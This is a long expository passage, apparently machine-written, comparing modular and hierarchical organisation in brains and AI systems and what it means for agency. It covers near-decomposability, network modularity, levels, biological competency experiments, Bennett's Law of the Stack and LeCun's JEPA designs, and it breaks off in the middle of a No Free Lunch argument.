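# Modular and hierarchical organisation in brains and AI systems, and what it means for agency

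## Modules, levels and degrees of agency

In brains, neurons form small circuits, circuits form regions, and regions form networks that span the cortex. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind*, a theoretical account of how evolution shaped the brain, describes this pattern as self-similar, meaning that each node of the network is itself a smaller network. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, are designed quite differently. Most of a language model is one kind of layer repeated dozens of times, and one training process adjusts all of it together. Does this difference matter for agency, which is roughly a system's capacity to pursue goals and persist when things go wrong?

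Some of the disagreement about what modular and hierarchical organisation means for agency is only about words. Terms such as "module", "level", "hierarchy" and "flat" each have several meanings, so this section starts with them.

### What makes a part a module

The basic idea comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. A module is one of these subsystems. Its elements interact strongly with one another and weakly with those outside it.

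Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within any one room have nearly the same temperature after several hours, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the rooms have nearly the same temperature too. In a table of the rates of heat flow between each pair of cubicles, sorted by room, the large numbers all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and nothing outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε. In systems with such a table, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods and depends on them only in an aggregate way over long periods.

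The smallest version has two rooms of two cubicles each, all in a row. Heat crosses the partition between cubicles at rate r per degree of difference, and the wall between the rooms at rate ε. A temperature difference within a room decays at a rate of about 2r, and the difference between the two rooms' averages at about ε. If the wall insulates a hundred times as well as a partition, temperatures even out within each room about two hundred times as fast as they do between the rooms. Once each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the building's temperatures from then on.

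Someone managing the temperature of Simon's building could consider only the rooms and ignore the cubicles within them, which is why near-decomposability comes up in discussions of agency. But Simon's rooms do not regulate themselves. Each room's temperature drifts to the average of its cubicles. If each room had a thermostat, the manager could set a target and leave the adjustments to the thermostat. Modularity makes this kind of delegation easier, but a system can be modular without it.

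How weak do the links between parts have to be? Physicists who study networks answer with a score called modularity, written Q. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, defined it for any proposed division of a network into groups:

Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

Here eᵢᵢ is the fraction of all links that have both ends in group i, and aᵢ is the fraction of all link-ends that lie in group i. If links were placed without regard to the groups, a fraction of about aᵢ² would fall inside group i. So Q is the share of links inside groups minus the share expected there by chance. The subtraction is necessary because, as Newman points out in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, putting every node in one group trivially minimises the links between groups.

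Two triangles joined by a single link form a network of six nodes and seven links. Dividing the network at the joining link gives each triangle three of the seven links and half of the link-ends, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 5/14, or about 0.36. If the whole network is one group, all the links fall inside it, as they also would by chance, so Q = 1 − 1 = 0. A worse division separates the two outer corners of one triangle from the other four nodes and gives 6/49, or about 0.12. Six groups of one node each give about −0.17.

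Real networks with clear groups typically have modularity scores between 0.3 and 0.7, according to Newman and Girvan. They tested the measure on friendships that an observer had recorded in a university karate club before a quarrel split it in two. The best division into two groups scored around 0.4 and placed almost every member on the side they actually joined.

*Quality functions in community detection* (2007) gives two reasons to interpret Q carefully. The best achievable Q usually rises with the size of the network, and random networks can reach very high values through fluctuations alone. Comparing a brain's Q with a language model's would therefore mean little unless researchers first compared each with random networks of the same size.

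Q also measures only wiring, so the two triangles could be doing the same job, just as Simon's rooms all do. Functional specialisation, which means that a part does one job, is a separate property. Finding it requires disabling the part and seeing what fails.

### Four kinds of hierarchy

Modules can contain modules, and Simon used "hierarchy" for any system that one can analyse into successive sets of subsystems. In older usage the word implied authority, with a boss over each set of subordinates. Simon kept the term "formal hierarchy" for that. Later writers have ordered levels in still other ways, and four relations cover most of what they mean:

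- Containment. Cells make up tissues, and tissues make up organs.
- Command. A manager directs employees without being composed of them.
- Timescale. In Simon's building the room averages change over days and the differences between cubicles over hours.
- Abstraction. In the visual system, to take an example from *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, the area called V1 represents wavelength and the area called V4 represents categories of colour.

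These orderings often coincide, so people confuse them, as has happened with the visual cortex. Hilgetag and Goulas (2020), in *'Hierarchy' in the organization of brain networks*, found at least four uses of the word "hierarchy" in neuroscience, which overlap only partly with the list above. They discuss a famous wiring diagram of the macaque monkey's visual areas, which Felleman and Van Essen published in 1991. An area's height in the diagram depends on which cortical layers its connections leave from and arrive at, though viewers tend to assume it shows how many steps separate the area from the eye. Hundreds of thousands of different arrangements fit the layer rule equally well. The diagram is also a poor guide to how soon each area responds to a stimulus, whereas in computer models the pattern of which areas connect to which is enough to reproduce those response times nearly perfectly.

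Burnston and Haueis, in *Evolving Concepts of “Hierarchy” in Systems Neuroscience*, describe another ordering, in which a brain area ranks high if it is central to the network, regardless of what it represents. They leave open whether this ranking supports the one by abstraction, conflicts with it or describes something else. It is hard to assess a claim that the brain is hierarchical without knowing which ordering it refers to.

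### Why a layer is not a level

In *Levels*, the philosopher Carl Craver asks three questions about any use of the term: what kinds of items are being ranked, what makes one item higher than another, and what places two items at the same level. An organ is a working whole and its cells are its working parts, and the organ ranks higher because it contains the cells. The layers of a neural network are stages in a computation, and one layer comes after another because it takes the other's output as its input.

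In a single pass through a network, earlier layers influence later ones, so the twentieth layer does not direct the nineteenth. It also does not contain the nineteenth or work more slowly. Of the four orderings, only abstraction might apply, if training happens to put more general features in later layers, and one has to look inside the trained network to find out.

Craver (2019), in *Levels of mechanisms*, accepts "levels of processing" as a proper use of the word "level", alongside levels of control such as boss and employee, and treats both as causal orderings. This usage is harmless as long as nobody concludes that a network with ninety layers has ninety levels of organisation. Layers are stages in a sequence, whereas a body's levels of organisation are nested, with organs containing tissues and tissues containing cells.

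### The transformer in outline

Most current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks with the same structure. In each block, an attention step adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately.

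Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, so a single running representation passes through the whole stack, and each block takes its input from it and adds its output to it. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the stack again.

Training begins by comparing those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The training procedure calculates how a small change to each weight in every block would reduce the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly at once. Later stages of training use other signals, such as ratings of whole answers or success at a task, but they usually still use a single score to adjust weights throughout the network.

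A transformer is flat in the sense that its designers set aside no part for planning or memory, gave no block authority over another, and gave no block its own objective. Simon counted a polymer like nylon, a long chain of identical units, as a very flat hierarchy because it divides directly into a great many units, with no groupings in between. A transformer's blocks similarly share one design, but each has its own weights, so training can give different blocks different work.

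The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* uses "flat" in another sense, to describe an agent that has no organisational structure and typically reasons at a single level of abstraction. In the book's example of a trip abroad, a hierarchical agent divides the trip into tasks such as booking tickets and getting to the airport, then keeps dividing those until it reaches single footsteps or web requests. A language model that writes out a plan and then works through the steps is reasoning at several levels of abstraction, even if its wiring is uniform. The two kinds of flatness are independent, and it is important not to confuse them.

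*Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) calls the transformer modular because all deep networks consist of stacked layers. That seems too generous by Salatiello's own definition, which requires strong connections inside a subsystem and weak ones to the elements of others. Every transformer block works on the same running representation, so nothing in the design makes the connections between blocks weaker than those within them. Simon met a similar difficulty in economics. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, much as a transformer's main channel has links to every block. Simon had to loosen his definition to accommodate consumption.

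Salatiello's other examples are better. In a mixture-of-experts model, a learned router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, so the designers have built in separate parts, even if one training signal adjusts them all. Other components, such as the "induction heads" that continue a repeated pattern, develop a recognisable function during training although nobody designed them for it.

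An AI system can have distinct parts even if the network inside it is uniform. The products that companies sell as AI agents combine a model with a runtime, the engineered program that runs the model's tools, keeps its memory and controls when it stops. The runtime itself has distinct parts that people designed, and it may start several copies of the model and have one direct the rest.

### Degrees of agency

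A system's degree of agency depends on how large and distant its goals can be, how many ways it has to reach them, and how much disturbance it can absorb. A traveller can plan a holiday six months ahead and, if the airline cancels the flight, book another, take a train or go somewhere else. A thermostat's only goal is to keep the present temperature at a set level, and all it can do is switch the heating on or off. The biologist Michael Levin calls the reach of a system's goals in space and time its "cognitive light cone".

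Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also treat agency as a matter of degree but doubt that a single scale can measure it. They place each agent as a point in a space whose dimensions are seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has very little of any of them. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a spot on the reef to anchor itself.

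They are surely right that some pairs of systems can't be ranked by agency. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, looks many moves ahead, but its world is a single board. The larva hardly looks ahead at all, yet it copes with a reef. We can't say which has more agency until we decide how much each dimension counts.

The two accounts differ in how much they refer to a system's internal workings. Representation and expectation are internal, and may be hard for outsiders to establish. An observer can test the size of goals, the variety of means and the recovery from disturbance by setting the system tasks and obstructing it. These criteria also leave open what the system is made of, which matters here because a definition of agency that required modules or levels would decide in advance whether agency depends on them.

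The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test for whether a system has goals at all also relies on its observable behaviour. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physics. The second is to work from its design, assuming that it functions as its makers intended. The third, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat it as having beliefs and goals and work out what it would be rational for it to do. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted in this third way therefore has beliefs and goals.

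The intentional stance works on a thermostat but adds nothing, because the thermostat's behaviour is easy to predict from its design. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from its code, but assuming that it wants to win and sees that the rook is undefended works quite well. A language model working on a long programming task looks more like the chess program. Knowing what it has been asked to fix is far more useful for predicting which file it will open next than knowing that it consists of repeated blocks.

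One objection is that this test makes agency depend on the observer, since a being who could calculate the physics would not need to talk about goals. Dennett replied that such a being would still miss a real pattern in the behaviour. Whether or not he is right, the test is a practical way to check whether goals belong in the description, though it does not measure how large the goals are or how well they survive interference.

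Reliability, the probability that a component or system does its task correctly under stated conditions, is also different from agency. A thermostat that switches at the right temperature a million times in a row is extremely reliable, but it has little agency because it has nothing else to try if the boiler breaks down. An explorer who sets out for the pole with several routes and a plan for each kind of bad weather has a great deal of agency, but may well fail. A test of agency changes the conditions to see what the system does next, rather than counting successes under fixed conditions as a test of reliability does. Making every part of a system more reliable therefore does not, by itself, give the whole any larger goals.

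## The view that agency needs competent parts at every level

Some researchers think that the parts of a living body regulate themselves at every level, from molecules to organs, and that the body owes much of its agency to them. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) present building from competent parts as evolution's method and suggest that AI could benefit from it. Bennett (2024) goes further in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, offering a proof that a system can't adapt well at its top level unless its lower levels have enough freedom.

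The biological argument is that no genome can list in advance every injury, poison and food shortage an animal will meet. The animal's own parts also age, mutate and die, so a plan that relied on every part behaving as expected would soon fail. But if each part can correct its own errors, the level above only has to set targets, and the targets can stay the same while the parts change.

Pezzulo and Levin take their definition of intelligence from the psychologist William James, who is said to have described it as a fixed goal with variable means of reaching it. For example, a thirsty person can open the fridge, ask a waiter for water or, if stranded on an island, light a fire to attract a passing ship.

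### Parts with goals of their own

Levin calls a body whose parts all solve problems a "multiscale competency architecture". *Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) describes such a body as one in which cells, tissues and organs can each adjust to injuries or internal changes and still complete their own tasks. Cells can do this because they descend from single-celled organisms that had to survive alone. Evolution therefore does not have to specify every step in building a body. It can produce signals that change the cells' goals, and the cells then carry out the steps needed to reach them.

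In experiments on frog embryos, researchers injected a few cells with genetic instructions for an ion channel, a protein that lets charged atoms through the cell's membrane. This changed the pattern of voltages in the tissue, and the tissue grew an eye where frogs don't have one. The injected cells also induced neighbours that hadn't been injected to help form the eye. The researchers didn't specify how to make a lens or which genes to use, but left those details to the cells.

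A goal here is a state that a system works to reach or restore, so a thermostat has one, and a cell can have one without thinking. The cognitive light cone measures the size of the largest goal a system can pursue. A single cell's goals extend over a few thousandths of a millimetre and a few minutes. When cells share electrical signals, the group can maintain a much larger target, such as the shape of a whole limb. An axolotl that loses a leg will regrow it, even though no individual cell has any information about what a leg is.

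The cone has several dimensions, which don't always grow together. Pezzulo and Levin give the example of the honeybee, which can navigate over long distances but may not look far ahead in time. Cones can also shrink. On their account, this happens in cancer, when cells stop working towards the body's goals and return to the much smaller goals of a single cell.

### Three experiments on bodies

Biologists transplanted frogs' eyes to other parts of the body for decades before anyone showed that the eyes worked, according to Science News' *Tadpoles with eyes in their tails see the light*. Levin and his colleague Douglas Blackiston removed tadpoles' normal eyes and grafted new ones onto their tails. Some of the tadpoles could then tell red light from blue.

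In *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning*, Blackiston, Vien and Levin (2017) ran a later version with clearer numbers. They moved the tissue that would become an eye from one embryo to the tail region of another, and removed the second embryo's own developing eyes. The tissue grew into an eye of normal shape and size, with its lens facing outwards. Each tadpole then swam in a dish lit with red and blue light. A camera tracked it, and a computer gave it a small electric shock whenever it was in the red. After a rest, the researchers checked whether it had learned to avoid red.

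Of the tadpoles with normal eyes, 76% learned, compared with 5% of the blind ones. Among blind tadpoles with an eye grafted onto the tail, 11% learned, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Most of these grafts had grown few nerves into the body, so the researchers gave some animals zolmitriptan, a drug that activates certain serotonin receptors and makes the grafts grow many more. Of 24 tadpoles whose grafts had responded to the drug, eight learned. The drug probably didn't work by improving learning in general, because tadpoles with normal eyes learned less often when they grew up in it.

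The researchers examined the brains of 20 tadpoles with tail grafts and found no nerves from the grafts. The signals must have taken another route, and Pezzulo and Levin say the grafts' nerves connect to the spinal cord.

It is remarkable that this works at all, since no tadpole's ancestors had eyes on their tails. But when Pezzulo and Levin say that these animals have functional vision, they leave out how many of them fail to learn. The experiment also combines two abilities. The tissue builds a good eye in the wrong place, which is evidence of competence at a low level. Nobody doubted that the animal as a whole can learn, and that is what the nervous system's use of an unusual input is evidence of.

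The second experiment involves flatworms called planarians, which can regrow their heads. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) describe putting planarians in barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes. Nerve cells depend on those channels. The worms' heads disintegrated, and then the worms grew new heads that could tolerate the barium. Pezzulo and Levin regard this as a search problem. The worm's cells could change the activity of tens of thousands of genes, and somehow they find the few changes that help against a poison their ancestors never encountered.

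The 2019 study pooled genetic material from many worms, so it couldn't show whether they had all found the same solution. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, repeated the experiment with 50 worms, keeping each in its own dish of barium so they could study them individually. Most lost their heads and regrew them, but some died. In 12 that had recovered, 69 of 39,721 genes were more active than in undisturbed worms and 63 were less active. Several of the more active genes help to control the flow of ions. By comparison, 1,853 genes changed their activity in worms that had regrown from a piece of tail in ordinary water.

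The response to barium is small and looks well targeted, but it is less clear whether the cells searched for it. Kapsetaki and colleagues found one robust pattern among the worms and perhaps a variant of it. If each worm had found its own solution by trial and error, we might expect more variety. An inherited response to disturbed ion levels could produce the same pattern, even if none of the worm's ancestors were ever exposed to barium. We also can't tell from gene activity in the survivors which of the 132 changes protects the head. To find out, researchers would have to block those genes and see which worms still recovered.

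The third experiment is the simplest, and I think the best evidence for competence below the level of the whole animal. A cross-section of one of the tiny tubes in a newt's kidney normally shows a ring of eight to ten cells around a central channel. Biologists can produce newts whose cells carry extra copies of the genome, which makes the cells larger. According to Pezzulo and Levin, these newts stay the same size, but fewer cells form each ring. If the cells are large enough, a single cell bends around to form the channel.

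Normally the tube's shape depends on cells communicating with their neighbours. The giant cell gets the same shape by bending its internal skeleton, which fits James's definition very well. A sceptic might explain both cases by some fixed rule about the channel's width, without mentioning goals. That wouldn't rule out goals as Pezzulo and Levin define them, because their definition is meant to include thermostats, which also follow a fixed rule. A bigger problem is that they don't say how often the tubes form correctly.

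Together, the experiments are good evidence that bodies have competent parts. They don't show that a system needs such parts to have large goals, because none of them compares a body made of competent cells with one made of passive cells. Nobody knows how to build a tadpole from passive cells. The tadpole and flatworm results also come from Levin's own laboratory, so replication elsewhere would be especially valuable.

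### Five design principles and the contrast with AI

In *Bio-inspired AI*, Dehghani and Levin (2024) describe conventional AI as an attempt to get intelligence from components that have no goals and no model of the world. They say that in biology every component regulates itself, and higher levels steer that self-regulation towards larger goals. Pezzulo and Levin divide this contrast into five principles.

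| Principle | In organisms | In most current AI, according to Pezzulo and Levin |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Staying alive requires an organism to act, learn and choose its own goals from the start | People choose the data, tasks and rewards, and treat autonomy as something to add later |
| Self-assembly from active parts | Cells that can already look after themselves form tissues, and new abilities build on old ones | One central program controls passive hardware |
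| Continuous rebuilding | Bodies replace their parts and brains reconstruct their memories while abilities survive | Designers fix the architecture, and learning a new task can erase an old one |
| Use of physical constraints | Gravity and the shape of the body do some of the work of walking | Few systems exploit the physics of their hardware or surroundings |
| Pervasive signalling | Signals across a tissue carry a goal, and cells find ways to reach it | Connections and learning rules are mostly fixed or the same everywhere |

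Their best illustration of the fifth principle is a salamander with a tail grafted onto its side. The tail slowly turns into a limb, and the cells at its tip become fingers. Those cells weren't injured, and nothing in their immediate surroundings explains the change. It makes sense only in relation to the layout of the whole body.

Only self-assembly and signalling are directly about levels. An AI system built from a uniform network could still choose its own goals or keep learning throughout its life. Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge that their principles are incomplete and differ in kind. They also acknowledge that the contrast is shrinking, because developers now use methods such as self-play, in which a system learns by competing against itself, and make the runtimes around models more autonomous.

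The contrast in signalling is overstated for transformers. Training fixes the rule for computing attention, but the text determines which positions exchange information. A runtime that lets one copy of a model set tasks for several others also passes goals down and leaves those copies to work out how to achieve them. Still, nothing in such a system resembles a cell that would look after itself if the rest disappeared.

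Building a system from parts with very little autonomy might be an advantage. Parts with goals of their own can act against the whole, so a body has to spend effort keeping them in line. Engineers avoid this problem by using parts that have little autonomy, and by correcting errors at each level so that the level above can ignore them. Pezzulo and Levin make this point when they explain why robots don't get cancer. Competent parts therefore have drawbacks as well as benefits, and the benefits are greatest where parts are unreliable and conditions unpredictable, as they are in a body.

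Pezzulo and Levin believe that current AI systems still have little to match the flexibility of organisms. To test such claims, they propose studying animals and machines with the same methods, for instance by disturbing a system and seeing whether it still reaches its goal. This would be more informative than a list of differences. Levin has a stake in the answer, because a company that hopes to work on bio-inspired AI funds research in his laboratory, as the paper discloses. However, Dehghani and Levin warn that sticking too strictly to biological models could hold AI design back.

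### The Law of the Stack

Bennett asks where in a system adaptation can take place. A program written in Python depends on an interpreter written in C, which depends on machine code, which depends on a chip. In most AI systems, the model at the top can change, while the chip and the list of basic operations it can perform (its instruction set) stay fixed. In an animal, cells and organs adapt as well. Bennett calls any such series of levels a "stack".

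He distinguishes delegation from distribution, which is spreading work among many parts. A company can train a model on thousands of chips without delegating anything to them. An unplugged chip doesn't carry on pursuing the company's goals, but a cell outside the body may well pursue goals of its own.

Bennett's stack covers both the hierarchy in a body, where larger parts contain smaller ones, and the hierarchy of abstraction in a computer, where Python and machine code are two descriptions of what one chip is doing. His proof is so general because it has to work for both.

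The proof begins with a set of possible states of the world. A fact such as "the arm is up" is true in some states and false in others. Each level has a **vocabulary**, a finite list of facts it can express. Bennett counts actions as expressions, so someone who raises an arm has expressed the fact that it is up. A statement is any selection of facts that can all be true together.

A **policy** is a statement that a system commits itself to. It is correct for a task if, given the task's inputs, it allows all the correct outputs and no others.

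Most policies leave some facts undecided. Suppose the vocabulary contains three facts: the arm is up, the hand is open, and the hand is a fist. A system whose policy is "the arm is up" can do nothing more, open its hand, or make a fist, but it can't open its hand and make a fist at once. The policy therefore has three completions, which are statements that include it and may add to it. The set of completions is the policy's extension, Ext(π), and the number of completions, |Ext(π)|, is its **weakness**.

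Weakness is an advantage in this theory because a weaker policy leaves more options open. Bennett argues that if two policies fit past experience equally well, the weaker one is more likely to work in new situations. He cites his own earlier experiments, in which a system that preferred weaker policies outperformed one that preferred simpler policies by 110% to 500%.

Each completion of the lower level's policy becomes a fact that the level above can express. In the example, the upper level can express that the arm is up, that it is up with the hand open, or that it is up with the hand in a fist. If the lower policy had fixed the hand as well as the arm, the upper level could express only one fact.

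The Law of the Stack puts a limit on what the upper level can do with its vocabulary:

ε + |O| ≤ 2^|Ext(π)|

Here π is the lower level's policy and O is the set of correct outputs for the upper level's task. The upper level's utility, ε, is the weakness of its weakest correct policy minus |O|. The left-hand side adds |O| back, so it equals that policy's weakness, which is the number of completions the policy allows.

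The proof consists of three counts:

1. Every completion of the upper policy is a statement that the upper level can make, so there can't be more completions than statements.
2. Every statement is a selection from the upper vocabulary. With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible selections, because each fact is either in or out, so there are at most 2ⁿ statements.
3. Every fact in the upper vocabulary comes from a completion of the lower policy. Two completions might be true in exactly the same states and produce only one fact, so n is at most |Ext(π)|.

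If the lower policy has three completions, the limit is 2³ = 8. If it has ten, the limit is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The mathematics is sound, but the limit can be very loose. In the example with the arm, two of the eight selections combine an open hand with a fist, so only six are possible statements. Now suppose the hand has nine positions and can be in only one at a time. With the bare policy "the arm is up", that makes ten completions. A statement can include one of the nine positions or none, and can include or omit "the arm is up". The upper level therefore has 10 × 2 = 20 statements, while the limit is 1,024.

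A weaker policy at the lower level raises the limit on the upper level's utility, but doesn't guarantee that the upper level gets any closer to that limit. Bennett concludes that the upper level's utility can't increase unless the lower policy becomes weaker, but this doesn't follow if the system starts well below the limit.

The number of statements available to the upper level depends on how the lower policy's completions combine as well as how many there are. Suppose a policy has eight completions. If these are "the arm is up" and seven hand positions that exclude one another, the upper level has 16 statements. If they instead come from three additions that the system can combine freely, such as opening the hand, smiling and bending a knee, all eight can be true together and the upper level has the full 256 statements. The lower policy is equally weak in both cases.

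### Is a fixed processor a bottleneck?

Bennett compares a fixed level to a window that can't move. On this view, a chip's instruction set limits what software can do with the chip, which is why there's a market for field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture.

But a fixed level need not be narrow. Suppose a chip's design never changes and only ten bits of its memory are free. A statement about the memory can set each bit to 0, set it to 1 or leave it unspecified, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 completions. Under the Law of the Stack, the upper level can then have at most 2^59,049 completions, a number with almost 18,000 digits.

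The limit can be loose, so the upper level may not be able to use all of these statements. Any setting of the ten bits makes 1,024 of the completions true, one for each choice of which bits to mention. Since these can all be true together, every selection from them is a possible statement, which gives the upper level at least 2^1,024 statements. Real chips have billions of bits, so if AI systems adapt badly, a shortage of statements is very unlikely to be the reason.

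Organisms depend on fixed levels too. No cell can change the laws of chemistry, and nearly all life uses the same genetic code. Chemistry allows so many combinations that the levels above it can vary widely, and the same is true of a general-purpose processor.

Bennett's better argument is about efficiency. He defines "intelligence" as how efficiently a system adapts, measured by the examples and energy it needs, and explicitly excludes how well it performs once it has learned. A fixed processor might be able to run any program but still waste a lot of energy on some of them. Programs in C can be much more efficient than equivalent ones in Python, and reconfigurable chips can be more efficient still.

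This is plausible, but the Law of the Stack doesn't establish it. The theorem counts possible statements, not energy or the number of examples a system needs to find a good policy. The comparison with Python also doesn't show that the lower levels have to adapt by themselves, since a programmer can rewrite a program in C without changing the chip.

The definition also limits what Bennett's conclusion means for agency. In his sense, a system could do a task better than any animal and still count as less intelligent, because it needed a million examples to learn the task. Efficient adaptation is very useful when something unexpected happens and there's little time to learn, but it has less to do with how large or distant a system's goals are. Bennett also limits the claim to the way people usually build AI now.

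### Neurons that play Pong

Bennett's main example of biological efficiency comes from Khajehnejad, Razi and Habibollahi (2024), in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*. They used DishBrain, a system in which a dense grid of electrodes connects neurons growing in a dish to a computer running a simplified version of the video game Pong.

The researchers compared these cultures with three reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, which learn by trial and error from rewards. They limited the algorithms to the amount of play a culture could fit into the same period of real time. Under that limit, the cultures did better on a range of measures. They also learned faster than the algorithms when the researchers varied the kind of information the players received.

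This comparison suits a claim about efficiency, and the result is striking for such simple cultures. But the time limit matters, because software can play far more games in an afternoon than a culture can, and a developer who wanted a good Pong player would let it. The result therefore concerns how much each system learns from a given amount of play, and leaves open which would eventually play better.

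The result is weaker evidence for the Law of the Stack. Living neurons differ from a reinforcement learning algorithm in many ways besides having lower levels that adapt, and any of these differences might explain the result. Bennett mentions two other common explanations for the efficiency of living things. One is that they start with built-in assumptions that suit the world, and the other is active inference, a theory in which organisms act and update their beliefs to reduce surprise.

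To isolate the effect of delegation, researchers would need to let a system's lower levels adapt in some trials and freeze them in others, keeping everything else the same. Bennett proposes similar experiments, including some in which the hardware and software learn together.

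## Whether AI's organisation should be designed, learned or assembled

Pezzulo, Levin and Bennett draw their lessons from living things, but engineers have to decide how an AI agent will get its organisation. People can design its parts and levels, training can produce them, or developers can join a trained model to ordinary software. Most AI agents now in use follow the third approach, but there are serious arguments for all three.

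### LeCun's six modules

The best-known design comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he published it. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asks why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, when self-driving systems were still less reliable after millions of trials. He answers that the teenager already has a world model, an internal model of how the world works, and can predict what happens to a car that takes a bend too fast.

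LeCun's agent has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts what would follow from a sequence of actions.
- The cost module gives each state a single number for how bad it is. One part of this module is fixed and plays the role of pain or hunger. The other part, the critic, learns to predict the fixed part's future values.
- Short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states along with their costs.
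- The actor proposes sequences of actions.
- The configurator adjusts the other five to suit the task.

To decide what to do, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results, and the cost module scores them. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the score. After enough rounds, the agent carries out the first action and starts again from the new situation.

LeCun chooses what each module does but leaves most of its contents to learning. He also wants every module to be differentiable, meaning software can calculate how a small change in one module would alter the quantity to be minimised. A single training signal could therefore adjust nearly the whole agent, much as it does in a transformer.

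The world model doesn't have to predict everything. As Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains, a driver has to anticipate other cars but not the position of every leaf on the trees. LeCun proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns the present (say, a few seconds of video) into a vector, another does the same for what comes next, and a predictor estimates the second vector from the first. The encoders can leave out details that are too hard to predict. Prediction would be trivial if they always produced the same vector, so training also rewards them for keeping information about their input.

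One JEPA can take another's vectors as its input, forming a hierarchy in which the higher level predicts further ahead, more abstractly and in less detail. A driver, for example, can predict the car's exact path for only the next few seconds, but can predict roughly when a half-hour journey will end.

Planning then runs from the top down. The upper level looks for a sequence of abstract actions that would achieve the overall goal. Each abstract action is a condition for the lower level to meet, such as having the ingredients for a crêpe properly mixed, and the lower level works out the movements that would meet it.

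This is a kind of delegation, since the upper level sets a target and the lower one works out how to reach it. But the lower levels of LeCun's agent have no goals except the ones they receive, so unlike cells, they would have nothing to do without the level above. All the agent's basic drives are in one fixed part of the cost module.

The biggest gap in LeCun's proposal is the configurator, which he calls its most mysterious part. It is supposed to divide a complex task into subgoals that the agent can achieve one by one, but he leaves open how it could learn to do this. This ability matters most for agency, because an agent can't pursue large and distant goals without it.

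### What has come of the design

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), LeCun and his colleagues at Meta trained a JEPA on over a million hours of internet video. They then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach it what a robot's actions do. With no further training, it controlled robot arms in two laboratories, picking up objects and placing them to match a picture of the desired result. This is good evidence that a system can learn most of its world model by watching.

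According to *H-JEPA* (2026), earlier JEPA models that could plan actions made all their predictions in a single representation, often at a single timescale. Those models are therefore not evidence for planning at several levels. *H-JEPA* describes a version in which each level has its own representation, and reports that it plans better than a single-level version while using much less computation.

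*WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes planning with four levels. One step at the top level covers 40 steps in the environment, and the steps at the levels below cover 20, 10 and 5. The planner divides the first 40-step stretch into two of 20, the first of those into two of 10, and the first of those into two of 5. The agent carries out these first ten steps and then plans again, so it plans the near future in detail and the distant future only roughly. The search still takes a lot of computation, because at each level the planner tries between 25 and 800 starting sequences and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* replaces those rounds with a single pass through a network that proposes good candidates.

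Here the subgoals are states to reach at fixed intervals that the designers chose. Fixed intervals may be fine for pushing a block across a table, but commuting to work, LeCun's own example, includes opening a door, which takes two seconds, and catching a train, which may take an hour. An agent that could find such unequal divisions for itself would fill much of the gap that LeCun left.

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. The company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, although LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reported that it had no product or research results of its own at the time. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end in July 2026.

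One of LeCun's original arguments for that view now looks weak. He wrote in 2022 that it was essentially impossible to give such models a goal while they were running, but people now do so with a sentence of text. His other main argument, about uncertainty, is that a language model can give a probability to every possible next word, but no system can list every possible next frame of a video. This is a reason to predict abstract representations instead of raw images, and it would apply equally to an agent with only one level.

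### Does the No Free Lunch theorem favour modules?

Salatiello makes a more general case for modularity, starting from how wasteful current AI is. Training the language model GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, about 400 times as much energy as a human brain uses in 18 years. The comparison leaves out the energy used in the brain's evolution, and it compares one person's brain with a model that millions of people can use, but the gap is still large.

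Salatiello uses the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, to argue that modules would help. The theorem is about inductive bias, the assumptions that let a learning method go beyond its data. Suppose every day is either sunny or wet, and a forecaster sees the weather on two days and has to predict the third. Of the eight possible three-day sequences, two match whatever the forecaster saw, one ending in sun and the other in rain. If all eight sequences count equally, every forecasting rule is right half the time.

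The same holds for any two learning methods, A and B:

Σ S(A, f) = Σ S(B, f)

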